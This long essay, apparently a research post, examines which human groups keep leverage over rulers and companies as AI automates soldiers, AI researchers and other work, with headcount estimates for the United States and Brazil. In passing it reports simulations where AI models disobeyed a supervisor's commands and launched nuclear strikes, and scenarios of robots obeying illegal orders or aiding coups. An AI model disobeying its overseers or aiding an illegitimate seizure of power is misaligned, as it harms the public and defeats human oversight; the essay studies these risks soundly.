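Ukraine has used machines to do some of the most dangerous infantry work. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of its defence against Russia. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. But people controlled the machines remotely, others repaired them, and Ukraine went on conscripting soldiers. An operator can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. The number of people who have to agree to an attack falls only when one operator controls several machines or the machines choose their own targets.

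AI helped to select targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

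Little is known about what people did in this process. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten people had shared the approvals and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners had probably chosen many targets before the war, which would have left more time. Maven didn't replace the crews who launched the weapons, so those crews could still refuse. But people can refuse an unlawful strike only if they can recognise one, and a crew given a set of coordinates may have no way to check whether the target is a school.

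Police robots have mostly been tools that officers control. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill people in some situations, but reversed its decision a week later after protests. New York's police began testing a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, but officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months.

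American military policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons, as revised in January 2023, says they must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials can authorise weapons that select their own targets. One commander might satisfy the directive while sending out a thousand machines in place of a thousand soldiers, each of whom could have refused. The directive is also only department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

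Public opinion might restrain governments somewhat. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country people gave the least support to a system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But people who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to accept it, and that belief predicted their answers about four times as strongly as moral opposition to autonomous killing did. The question concerned defence on a battlefield, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would react to armed robots facing a crowd of their fellow citizens.

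### Whether machines could preserve the check

Robots still need people to maintain and command them, so some leverage might pass from soldiers to technicians and officers. Under near-universal automation, other machines would do the repairs. Until then, technicians could refuse to work, but the effect would be slow. If 2% of robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 87% would still work after a week, and most coups are over sooner than that. Commanders would have more leverage because they could withhold orders at once. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers today, which would make them easier to watch and cheaper to bribe.

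A more promising idea, which Forethought recommends, is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. Such systems might be more reliable than soldiers, because they wouldn't fear punishment or join whichever side seemed to be winning. Forethought also recommends arranging the chain of command so that no one person can direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, for example by requiring several senior officials to approve an order.

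Writing rules for military AI systems would be difficult. Forethought says that current systems only follow instructions, and that their human operators are responsible for using them legally. In one of its scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first, so the robots obey illegal orders in some circumstances. During a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A leader with AI advisers could also prepare a legal justification that the machines would accept.

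Disobedience can be valuable even when it breaks legitimate rules. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to notify his superiors, but he judged it a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system reported as missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI could allow for this kind of disobedience. A machine that followed every lawful order would presumably have passed on the warning. But greater freedom to disobey could also be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which AI models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

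Using copies of one AI system also makes it more likely that every unit obeys an unlawful order. Suppose a ruler gives such an order to 100 units, and each human commander has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a single AI system controls all 100 units and has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 obey is 90%. Real commanders don't decide independently, as Singh's account of coups shows, so the difference would be smaller in practice. But a ruler could test a copied system in advance to learn how every unit would respond, and could not do that with 100 officers.

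Governments could restore some of this variety by buying military AI from several suppliers. If three independent systems each have a 10% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all of them obey is 73%, compared with 90% for a single system. Forethought recommends using several suppliers mainly because it would make it harder for one company to secretly gain control of the whole force. This would work less well if one company's AI were far better than the rest, since the army would want to use it everywhere. It also wouldn't help if every supplier delivered machines that put the president's orders above the law.

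Suppliers can set limits in their contracts, which a government can't rewrite alone. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over restrictions the company wanted on military use of its systems. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to accept protections against coups now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is true of rival politicians who expect to take turns in office, but a ruler who already controls the army has much less to gain from such protections.

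### Whom soldiers would protect

If soldiers remained indispensable, the displaced majority would benefit only if soldiers used their leverage for other people. Soldiers have sometimes done this, as in April 1974, when junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. The country held free elections a year later. The officers were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, so ending the regime served them as well as the public.

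Some armies have helped the public and then turned against it. Egypt's army declined to fire on the crowds that forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. In July 2013 it removed his elected successor, and the next month security forces killed more than 800 protesters in Cairo in one day. In the Philippines, officers from the movement that had rebelled against Marcos later tried several times to overthrow his successor, Corazon Aquino.

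Governments also often treat armed workers better than other public employees, as Wisconsin did when it exempted police from a law restricting union bargaining. Near-universal automation would make this easier. A state with the output of today's American economy, about $30 trillion a year, could pay 50,000 soldiers $1 million a year each with less than 0.2% of that output. If most other people had no wages, soldiers would have a lot to lose by siding with them. Soldiers might still refuse to harm their own families, but a ruler could give those families the same privileges.

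The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, shows how far such a group can go in using its leverage for its own gain. After members of the Guard killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the guards backed Claudius, who paid each of them about five years' wages. In 193 the Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won it by promising each guard 25,000 sesterces.

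Julianus ruled for about nine weeks. A rival general, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, and the Senate had Julianus killed. Severus then summoned the guards to parade unarmed, surrounded them with his own troops and dismissed them all. He still needed soldiers, so he filled the Guard with men from his legions and raised the army's pay. A ruler with reliable machines could dismiss the guards without hiring anyone to replace them.

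## Employees of the leading AI companies

For now, a ruler who wants to replace soldiers with reliable machines needs researchers and engineers at a handful of companies to build them, and those employees could refuse or insist on safeguards. Press reports put OpenAI at about 4,500 employees in March 2026, Google DeepMind at about 6,000 in 2025, and Anthropic at more than 2,000 at the end of 2025. All three have probably grown since. Many of these employees sell products or support customers, so only a few thousand may know how to build a leading AI model.

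### Where their leverage comes from

Few people have experience of training a leading model, because few companies can afford to do it. Those companies compete for staff, so a good researcher who falls out with one employer can usually find another. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. But some employees have much more of this leverage than others. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign against the company's government contracts. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten who were hard to replace.

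Employees also learn what a model can do and how it fails before the public does. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. An employee who tells a regulator or a journalist what they know can therefore cause trouble for the company, even if it could easily replace them.

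Employees also have a less visible influence over how models behave. They choose training examples and write the rules that a model learns to follow, so a small team can affect how it treats hundreds of millions of users. Management can overrule them, though. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions. Management argues that this would harm productivity, so the system learns to refuse only illegal ones and would later carry out orders that the engineers might have refused.

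### Protests over military work

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protest changed what Google did but had little effect on the Pentagon. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* recounts that Palantir took over the work. Maven later helped select targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

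The most successful staff action at an AI company was the revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return and the resignation of the nonprofit board, whose stated duty was to humanity. Most of the board left. The employees risked little by threatening to quit, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, because the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

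In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its AI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

Turner tried to persuade Google to insist on such limits. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal without them. Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee military use. More than 600 employees, including directors and vice-presidents, later wrote to Google's chief executive, according to CXM's *What Google DeepMind’s Union Vote Tells Us About Leadership*. Google still signed a classified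 contract in April for "any lawful governmental purpose". Turner left, and thinks the campaign may at most have made the Pentagon more hesitant.

Some employees continued to protest. The day after Google announced the contract, the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday. In June, a Google director quit over the company's military contracts (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Liguori resigned in October, with the contract still in force (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

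*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that Google staff now appear to have limited leverage. The drop in participation supports this. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, while the 600 who signed in 2026 were about 0.3%. At OpenAI in 2023, over 90% of staff signed. Google also had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026, because the Pentagon had just shown that it would punish a company for refusing. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

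Turner's plan to rely on a few stars has not had a proper test. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic but, Turner believes, didn't use his full influence against Google's contract. He left Google in August along with several other prominent researchers, according to Fortune (2026), and hasn't publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. A threat to leave before April might have had more effect.

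### Warnings about losing control of AI

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It is therefore a request from an industry to a government and puts no pressure on employers. The signatories didn't threaten any action if the government ignored them.

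In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought their safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

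Coxon's post reached a very large audience. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, though the chief executives of leading AI companies also contributed to it by calling for a slowdown in the same days.

By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI after writing the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies should be run as carefully as nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

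On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. Biddle describes a wave of researchers who quit over fears about AI, but they left one at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI still had enough people to release stronger models in November.

These resignations drew attention to the risks but gave the companies little reason to change course. The OpenAI staff of 2023 had said what would make them stay, so the board could keep them by meeting their demand. Someone who has resigned has nothing to offer an employer in return for a concession, and can influence it only through the public, the government or former colleagues.

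### What happens as AI does the research

Employees' leverage may be temporary, because they are building AI that does their own work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. The amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level.

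These figures measure how much of the work people do, not how badly the company needs them. Suppose a research project once took one person a year, and AI can now do part of it instantly. People must still do the rest, perhaps choosing which experiments to run or deciding whether a surprising result is real.

| Share of each project that people must do | Projects per researcher per year | Researchers needed for 1,000 projects a year |
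|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0% | limited only by computing power | none |

If the researchers all refuse to work, the company loses all 1,000 projects in every row except the last. Each remaining researcher also becomes more important as AI takes over more of the work. When people do only 1% of it, the company loses 100 projects a year if one researcher leaves, but it loses none once AI can do that 1% as well.

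Thomas Kwa makes a related point about code, though other researchers at the evaluation organisation METR dispute Kwa's analysis. If an engineer spends half their time on other work that each piece of code requires, even instant coding can only double their output. A 45-fold increase would require that other work to have taken up no more than about 2% of their time, and it probably took up far more. So either AI is speeding up that other work too, or much of the extra code is less valuable.

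The drop would probably be less sudden in real research than in the table. A company could let AI do the last human tasks badly. If AI alone would complete 900 of the 1,000 projects, a walkout would reduce the company's research by 10%, which it might accept. A company that needs only ten people could also replace them more easily, or pay them so much that they wouldn't want to leave.

METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report on this subject, partly for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before full automation. By November this seemed to be happening. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. People could still be indispensable,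 but this suggests that they may not be for long.

Leverage from inside knowledge would weaken earlier. Forethought points out that a company with fewer human employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. If each of 1,000 researchers knew about a crime and had a 1% chance of reporting it, somebody would almost certainly report it. With ten researchers, the chance would be about 10%. Those ten could still halt the company's research, but the public would be much less likely to learn about the crime that gave them reason to.

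### Whether to stay or leave

Many employees who stay and many who leave agree about the danger, as Hubinger and Coxon did. Benton describes a dilemma for safety researchers, who may be taking part in something enormously harmful if they stay but may be replaced by less conscientious people if they quit.

Bengio (2026) accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough. Their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim, which is to make the next model easier to release. Bengio also rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, has to win the race because its rivals would be less responsible. His appeal to employees is partly recruitment, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. But employees who worry that leaving would end their safety work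 can continue it there.

The effect of an employee's departure depends on who replaces them. If a safety researcher would catch ten serious faults a year and the likely replacement would catch seven, leaving lets three more faults through each year, and the researcher would have to do enough good elsewhere to make up for them. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Leaving that kind of job removes no safety work, but it also slows the company very little if someone equally skilled is available.

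People who stay may lend a company credibility as well as skill. Robinson's reports told the public about the risks of each launch, but they may also have reassured people that somebody careful was in charge. Employees who accept the race as inevitable have leverage that they don't use. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted it and were just trying to do their own part safely.

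Still, some of them have a good reason to stay. If everyone who worries about AI leaves, the last employees the company still needs as it automates will be those least likely to refuse an order. Staying makes the most sense for people who have decided in advance what they would refuse to do and have colleagues prepared to refuse with them. A union is one way to organise joint refusal, and DeepMind staff held a union vote soon after Google signed its contract.

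### Shares

Most employees of these companies own shares in them, so they have some of the same interests as other owners. If an engineer has $5 million in shares and a military contract would raise the company's value by 2%, blocking the contract would cost the engineer $100,000. A commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* argues that paying DeepMind's staff in Google shares pulls them away from the laboratory's stated mission.

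Shares can also make it easier to leave, because employees who have sold enough of them don't need the next salary payment. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025. But employees who quit usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned. OpenAI's exit agreements used to let it cancel even shares that people had already earned if they wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI gave up the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it.

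If AI replaced all the staff, former employees who had kept their shares would have the same reason as other shareholders to resist heavy taxes on profits.

### Influence that could outlast the jobs

Employees could use their leverage now to secure rules that will still apply after they are gone. They already help write public documents that describe how a model should behave. Anthropic published one in January 2026 that instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives from bypassing such rules, but warns that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections.

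Google's principles show how easily a company can drop a promise. Its promise about weapons lasted less than seven years, although thousands of the employees who had wanted it may still have worked there. In the comments on the essay, Turner says the 2026 contract also commits Google to adjusting its safety measures to suit the military. For now, employees would have to make those adjustments, so they could refuse. If AI could make them, the decision would be entirely up to management.

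A company's charter is harder to change than a policy. Anthropic's charter gives independent trustees power over the board, and some commenters credit the charter for the company's refusal to give in to the Pentagon. Others doubt that a legal structure would have been enough if the company's leaders had wanted to agree. OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports the doubters, though a charter might constrain a company more once it has no employees who could revolt.

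Laws are harder still for a company to undo. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and employees who hear of such cases may hesitate to report dangers even when the law protects them.

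Whistleblower protection is useless when a company has no employees left to protect. Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, therefore wants companies to disclose more about how fast their AI is improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check their safety plans. These duties would apply even to a company with no human staff. But outsiders see only what the law or the company allows. Anthropic gave METR internal data for the November assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up.

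## How many people the surviving groups contain

Perhaps a few thousand people know how to build a leading AI model, while more than four million Americans work as nurses. Nobody has an official count of the people who would keep leverage under near-universal automation, because statistical agencies don't ask whether a machine could replace the workers they survey. Researchers have to infer the number from other evidence, and the result depends on which evidence they use. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the workers AI could replace but the public doesn't want replaced. The public would accept machines as cashiers, but the machines aren't ready. Cashiers therefore look safer than fraud examiners if researchers judge by what AI can do, but less safe if they judge by public opinion.

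### What each method counts

The most common tool is a task-exposure index. Researchers split each job into tasks, judge which ones AI could do, and average the results. Most take the task lists from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. If AI can do tasks that fill 60% of a bookkeeper's week, bookkeepers get a score of 60%.

Imas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this treats the effect on a job as proportional to the score. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain that it may not be proportional, because when software takes over a small part of a job, such as an academic's expense reports, workers spend the time on their other tasks, and demand for the workers may even rise. When automatic switching took over nearly everything a telephone operator did, demand for operators collapsed. Imas adds that the effect also depends on how many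 tasks a job has and how much more people buy when the job's product gets cheaper. He therefore thinks people worry too little about trucking and warehousing.

Imas also distrusts the underlying data. He told Patel that O*NET is rarely updated and "super low quality".

Even a perfect index of exposure to automation would not show how many people keep leverage once automation is near-universal. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) ranks management and science among the most exposed kinds of work, and construction, farming and maintenance among the least. Construction, mining, installation and repair employ about 13.6 million Americans, 8% of all workers. These jobs score low because physical work is still hard for machines, but under near-universal automation machines could do it. A low score therefore mostly suggests that a job would disappear later than others.

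Other researchers measure what people already use AI for. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) counts a task if a language model could in theory do it and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it helps a person get half weight. If a worker spends 40% of their time on tasks Claude does by itself, 20% on tasks where it helps and 40% on tasks where nobody uses it, the job's score is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

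A score based on actual use avoids some guesswork about what AI can do, but low use may only mean that an industry is slow to adopt AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. The score also leaves out robots and models from companies other than Anthropic.

Both methods give everyone in an occupation the same score. But Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, expect language models to divide office workers, with those who specialise in processing information leaving and losing pay while those who are good with customers stay and earn more. A headcount by job title would include both groups or neither.

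Surveys of public acceptance come closer to measuring which jobs people want humans to keep. But without the data on willingness to pay that Imas wants, no country has a sound figure for its relational sector.

Legal protection is easier to count. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 35.3 million workers, or 21.6% of everyone with a job, held an occupational licence in 2025. Some of them don't need it for their work. In 2018, 24.1% of workers had a licence or certificate. LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows* gives the share who needed one for their job as 84.4% of workers, which must mean 84.4% of those who had one. The count also doesn't show whether the law lets a machine do the same work, and it leaves out dockworkers, whose protection comes from a contract.

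The size of the owning group depends on how much someone has to own to count. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58% of American families held some stock in 2022, but that the median holding in the poorer half was $12,600, which would earn about $500 a year at a 4% return. Only 37% of adults hold stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account, according to The Motley Fool. The richest tenth of households is a more realistic limit for people who could live on their shares. Households in that tenth but below the top 1% hold an average of about $1.8 million in shares, which would earn $72,000 a year at the same return.

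### A count for the United States

Most figures below are 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and the agency's accompanying list of occupations. They are still a good guide because total employment has changed little, from 163.7 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 163.0 million a year later, according to the bureau's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. "Adults" means the about 275 million people aged 16 and over, including the armed forces but not people in institutions such as prisons.

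| Group | People | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 405,000 | 0.15% |
| Childcare workers | 1.1 million | 0.4% |
| Nurses and therapists | 6.0 million | 2.2% |
| Performers and athletes | 335,000 | 0.12% |
| Artists and craft workers | 504,000 | 0.18% |
| Police | 967,000 | 0.35% |
| Active-duty military | about 1.3 million | 0.5% |
| Staff of three leading AI companies | about 12,500 | 0.005% |
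| Workers with a licence | 35.3 million | 12.8% |
| Adults in the richest tenth of households | about 27.5 million | 10% |
| Adults in the richest 1% of households | about 2.75 million | 1% |

Several rows depend on how the group is defined. Therapists here include physical therapists and addiction counsellors as well as people who treat mental illness. Craft workers include jewellers, tailors and cabinetmakers. Counting carpenters, electricians and plumbers would add 2.9 million people, but little of their work is relational.

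The count of performers is probably too low, because the agency classifies people by their main job and many musicians earn most of their living from something else. Its estimates for small occupations, such as the 44,000 for athletes, are also imprecise because they come from a sample of households. The AI figure is the sum of press estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it includes people outside the United States but leaves out every other AI company.

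### From 12% of occupations to a share of jobs

In the survey of 940 occupations, Americans thought it morally wrong to automate about 12%, or roughly 113. That would protect 19.6 million jobs if all occupations were the same size, but there are 3.5 million registered nurses and about 40,000 marriage and family therapists, and each group counts as one occupation. The protected share of employment is the number of workers in the protected occupations divided by the total number of workers.

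The examples of off-limits occupations in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* include clergy, childcare workers, marriage and family therapists, administrative law judges and athletes. An article republished by SUFE, a university in Shanghai, adds funeral directors and artists. Together these occupations employ about 2.0 million people, or 1.2% of American workers, even counting judges of every kind.

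That figure is surely too low, since it covers only seven of about 113 occupations. The survey describes the protected group as work that involves caregiving, therapy or spiritual leadership. The total rises to 13.0 million people, or 8% of workers and less than 5% of adults, if the group also includes all nurses, nursing assistants, home carers, preschool teachers, social workers, counsellors, religious workers and performers. Adding schoolteachers would raise it to 11% of workers.

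The 12% probably corresponds to a smaller share of jobs, but how much smaller depends mostly on a few large occupations. Nurses, nursing assistants and home carers make up 5 of the 8 percentage points. If the public accepted machines in those jobs, most of the protected employment would disappear, but the share of occupations that are protected would barely change.

### Correcting the total

Adding every group in the American table, with the richest tenth as the owners, gives 73 million people, or 27% of adults, but this counts many of them twice. Nurses and most therapists need a licence, so about 6 million people appear in two rows. For the other occupations, licensing rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* suggest that another 0.9 million are counted twice. Some workers in the table also belong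 to rich households. If they are as likely to be rich as other adults, removing all the overlap leaves 63 million. The true number is probably a bit lower, because doctors and lawyers are richer than average.

A more important correction is for jobs that customers' preferences or the law only partly protect. Nobody knows how large the protected part is. Suppose it is half the hours in care, ministry, performance and craft, and a quarter of the hours in other jobs that require a licence. If employers combine the protected hours into full-time jobs, and no police, soldiers or AI staff lose their jobs, about 12.4 million protected workers remain. Protecting half the hours in the other licensed jobs, instead of a quarter, would add about 6 million.

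Displaced workers would then try to get into these jobs. Imas told Patel that telephone operators who lost their jobs between 1920 and 1940 mostly found other work, but at lower pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a similar effect when computers took over routine tasks. Inventory clerks' jobs became easier to enter, so the number of clerks grew by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Accounting clerks' jobs became more specialised, and the number of clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%.

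If one in fifteen displaced workers moved into care, craft or the other protected civilian occupations, the workforce there would double from about 10 million to 20 million. The fall in pay would depend on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how much more of this work customers buy as its price falls. In a simple model, doubling the number of workers multiplies pay by 2^(−1/e). Pay halves if e is 1, falls by 29% if e is 2, and falls by 75% if e is 0.5. New workers would probably enter childcare faster than nursing, because childcare requires less training and fewer of its workers need a licence.

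Protected workers also support other people. In 2025 there were 67 adults without a job for every 100 with one. If that ratio held for protected workers, they would support another 15 million adults, plus any children. The ratio could be much higher if displaced relatives moved in with them. The count of owners needs no such correction because it already includes every adult in their households.

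The table applies these corrections one after another. Its last column replaces the richest tenth of households with the richest 1%.

| Method of counting | Share of adults, counting the richest tenth | Share of adults, counting only the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all the groups | 27% | 18% |
| Remove double counting | 23% | 15% |
| Count only the protected part of each job | 14% | 5% |
| Let displaced workers crowd in | 17% | 9% |
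| Add adult dependants | 22% | 15% |

At least 73% of adults are outside the holdout groups in every row. The estimates vary a lot, mainly because of assumptions about licensed work and how much wealth makes someone an owner. The rise in the last two rows overstates the gain in leverage, because crowding adds workers whom employers can replace more easily, and dependants share a nurse's pay but have no work to withhold.

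### Why headcount is a poor guide to leverage

A group's size is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Suppose a childcare strike cost each family only $10 a day, as in the earlier example where a machine could do the job, and each of the 1.1 million workers looked after children from four families. The strike would cost families about $44 million a day. JPMorgan estimated that the 2024 dock strike, with around 45,000 strikers, cost $4 billion a day. The childcare workers would outnumber the dockworkers by about 25 to 1 but do roughly a ninetieth of the damage.

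The licensed workers are by far the largest occupational group in the count, but only about 13 million of them are health practitioners, educators or legal workers. The rest include many hairdressers and estate agents, whose refusal to work would put little pressure on a government. Police and soldiers make up less than 1% of adults but could bring down a government. A few hundred AI researchers might be able to stop a company's most important project, at least while it still needs them, but they are too few to affect the national percentage.

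Large numbers help most in elections, but even the highest estimate in the table would leave the holdout groups far short of a majority.

### Brazil

The count would be quite different in a middle-income country such as Brazil, which has about 160 million people aged 16 and over. Around 5 million people, or 3% of adults, own shares on its stock exchange, and most of them own little. Its armed forces number about 360,000, or 0.2% of adults. No Brazilian company trains a leading AI model, so almost nobody in the country has the leverage of an OpenAI or Anthropic researcher. Almost four in ten workers have informal jobs, so licences and union contracts offer less protection.

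Brazil also has about 6 million domestic workers, nearly 4% of adults. Counting all of them as relational workers could overstate the size of that group. Many families hire a cleaner or cook because wages are low, and might prefer a cheaper machine if one could do the work. The number who would pay extra to keep a person is unknown, and can't be inferred from the American survey because Brazilians may have different views about which jobs humans should do.

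## Whether the surviving groups would side with everyone else

Most adults would be outside the holdout groups, but they might still do well if people with leverage used it on their behalf. Members of a holdout group might do so because they could earn more if the majority had money to spend, because they expected to lose their own leverage next, or because they feared riots. They might also have parents or children displaced by automation, or think it wrong to leave people with nothing.

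### When the majority's income matters to others

Nurses, teachers and musicians have the clearest shared interest with the displaced majority, who would be most of their potential customers. These workers would gain from almost any policy that gave the majority an income. Soldiers would not gain from such a policy, because the state pays them whether or not the public has money.

Owners of companies that sell to the public also lose if people can't afford their products. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model (*The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026), a company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and the lost sales are spread across every company in the market.

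Suppose ten companies pay each worker $100 a day and a machine can do the same job for $30. Replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the rest on the ten companies' products. Together the companies therefore lose $35 in sales, but the one that replaced the worker bears only $3.50 of that. Suppose also that the extra cost of automating each job rises from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. Each company will then automate about 67% of its jobs, although all ten would make the most profit at 35%. Automation adds about $6 of daily profit per original job at 35%, but only about $1 at 67%.

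These owners would benefit from keeping more people in work, but none of them gains by automating less on its own. A voluntary agreement wouldn't last, because each company would profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would solve the problem, which gives owners a selfish reason to support one.

This interest has limits. Even in the best outcome for the owners, automation replaces a third of the workers. The interest also depends on workers spending more of their income on these products than owners do, so it is much weaker for a company that sells chips or AI services to other businesses. It is strongest early on, while most people still have wages to lose.

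### Fear of being next

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, studies when powerful groups protect one another. In a simple version of the model, each group has a fixed amount of power, and any set of groups with more than half the total can expel the rest. The remaining groups divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each wants fewer partners. But promises aren't binding, so a group that helps expel another has to consider whether its partners could expel it next.

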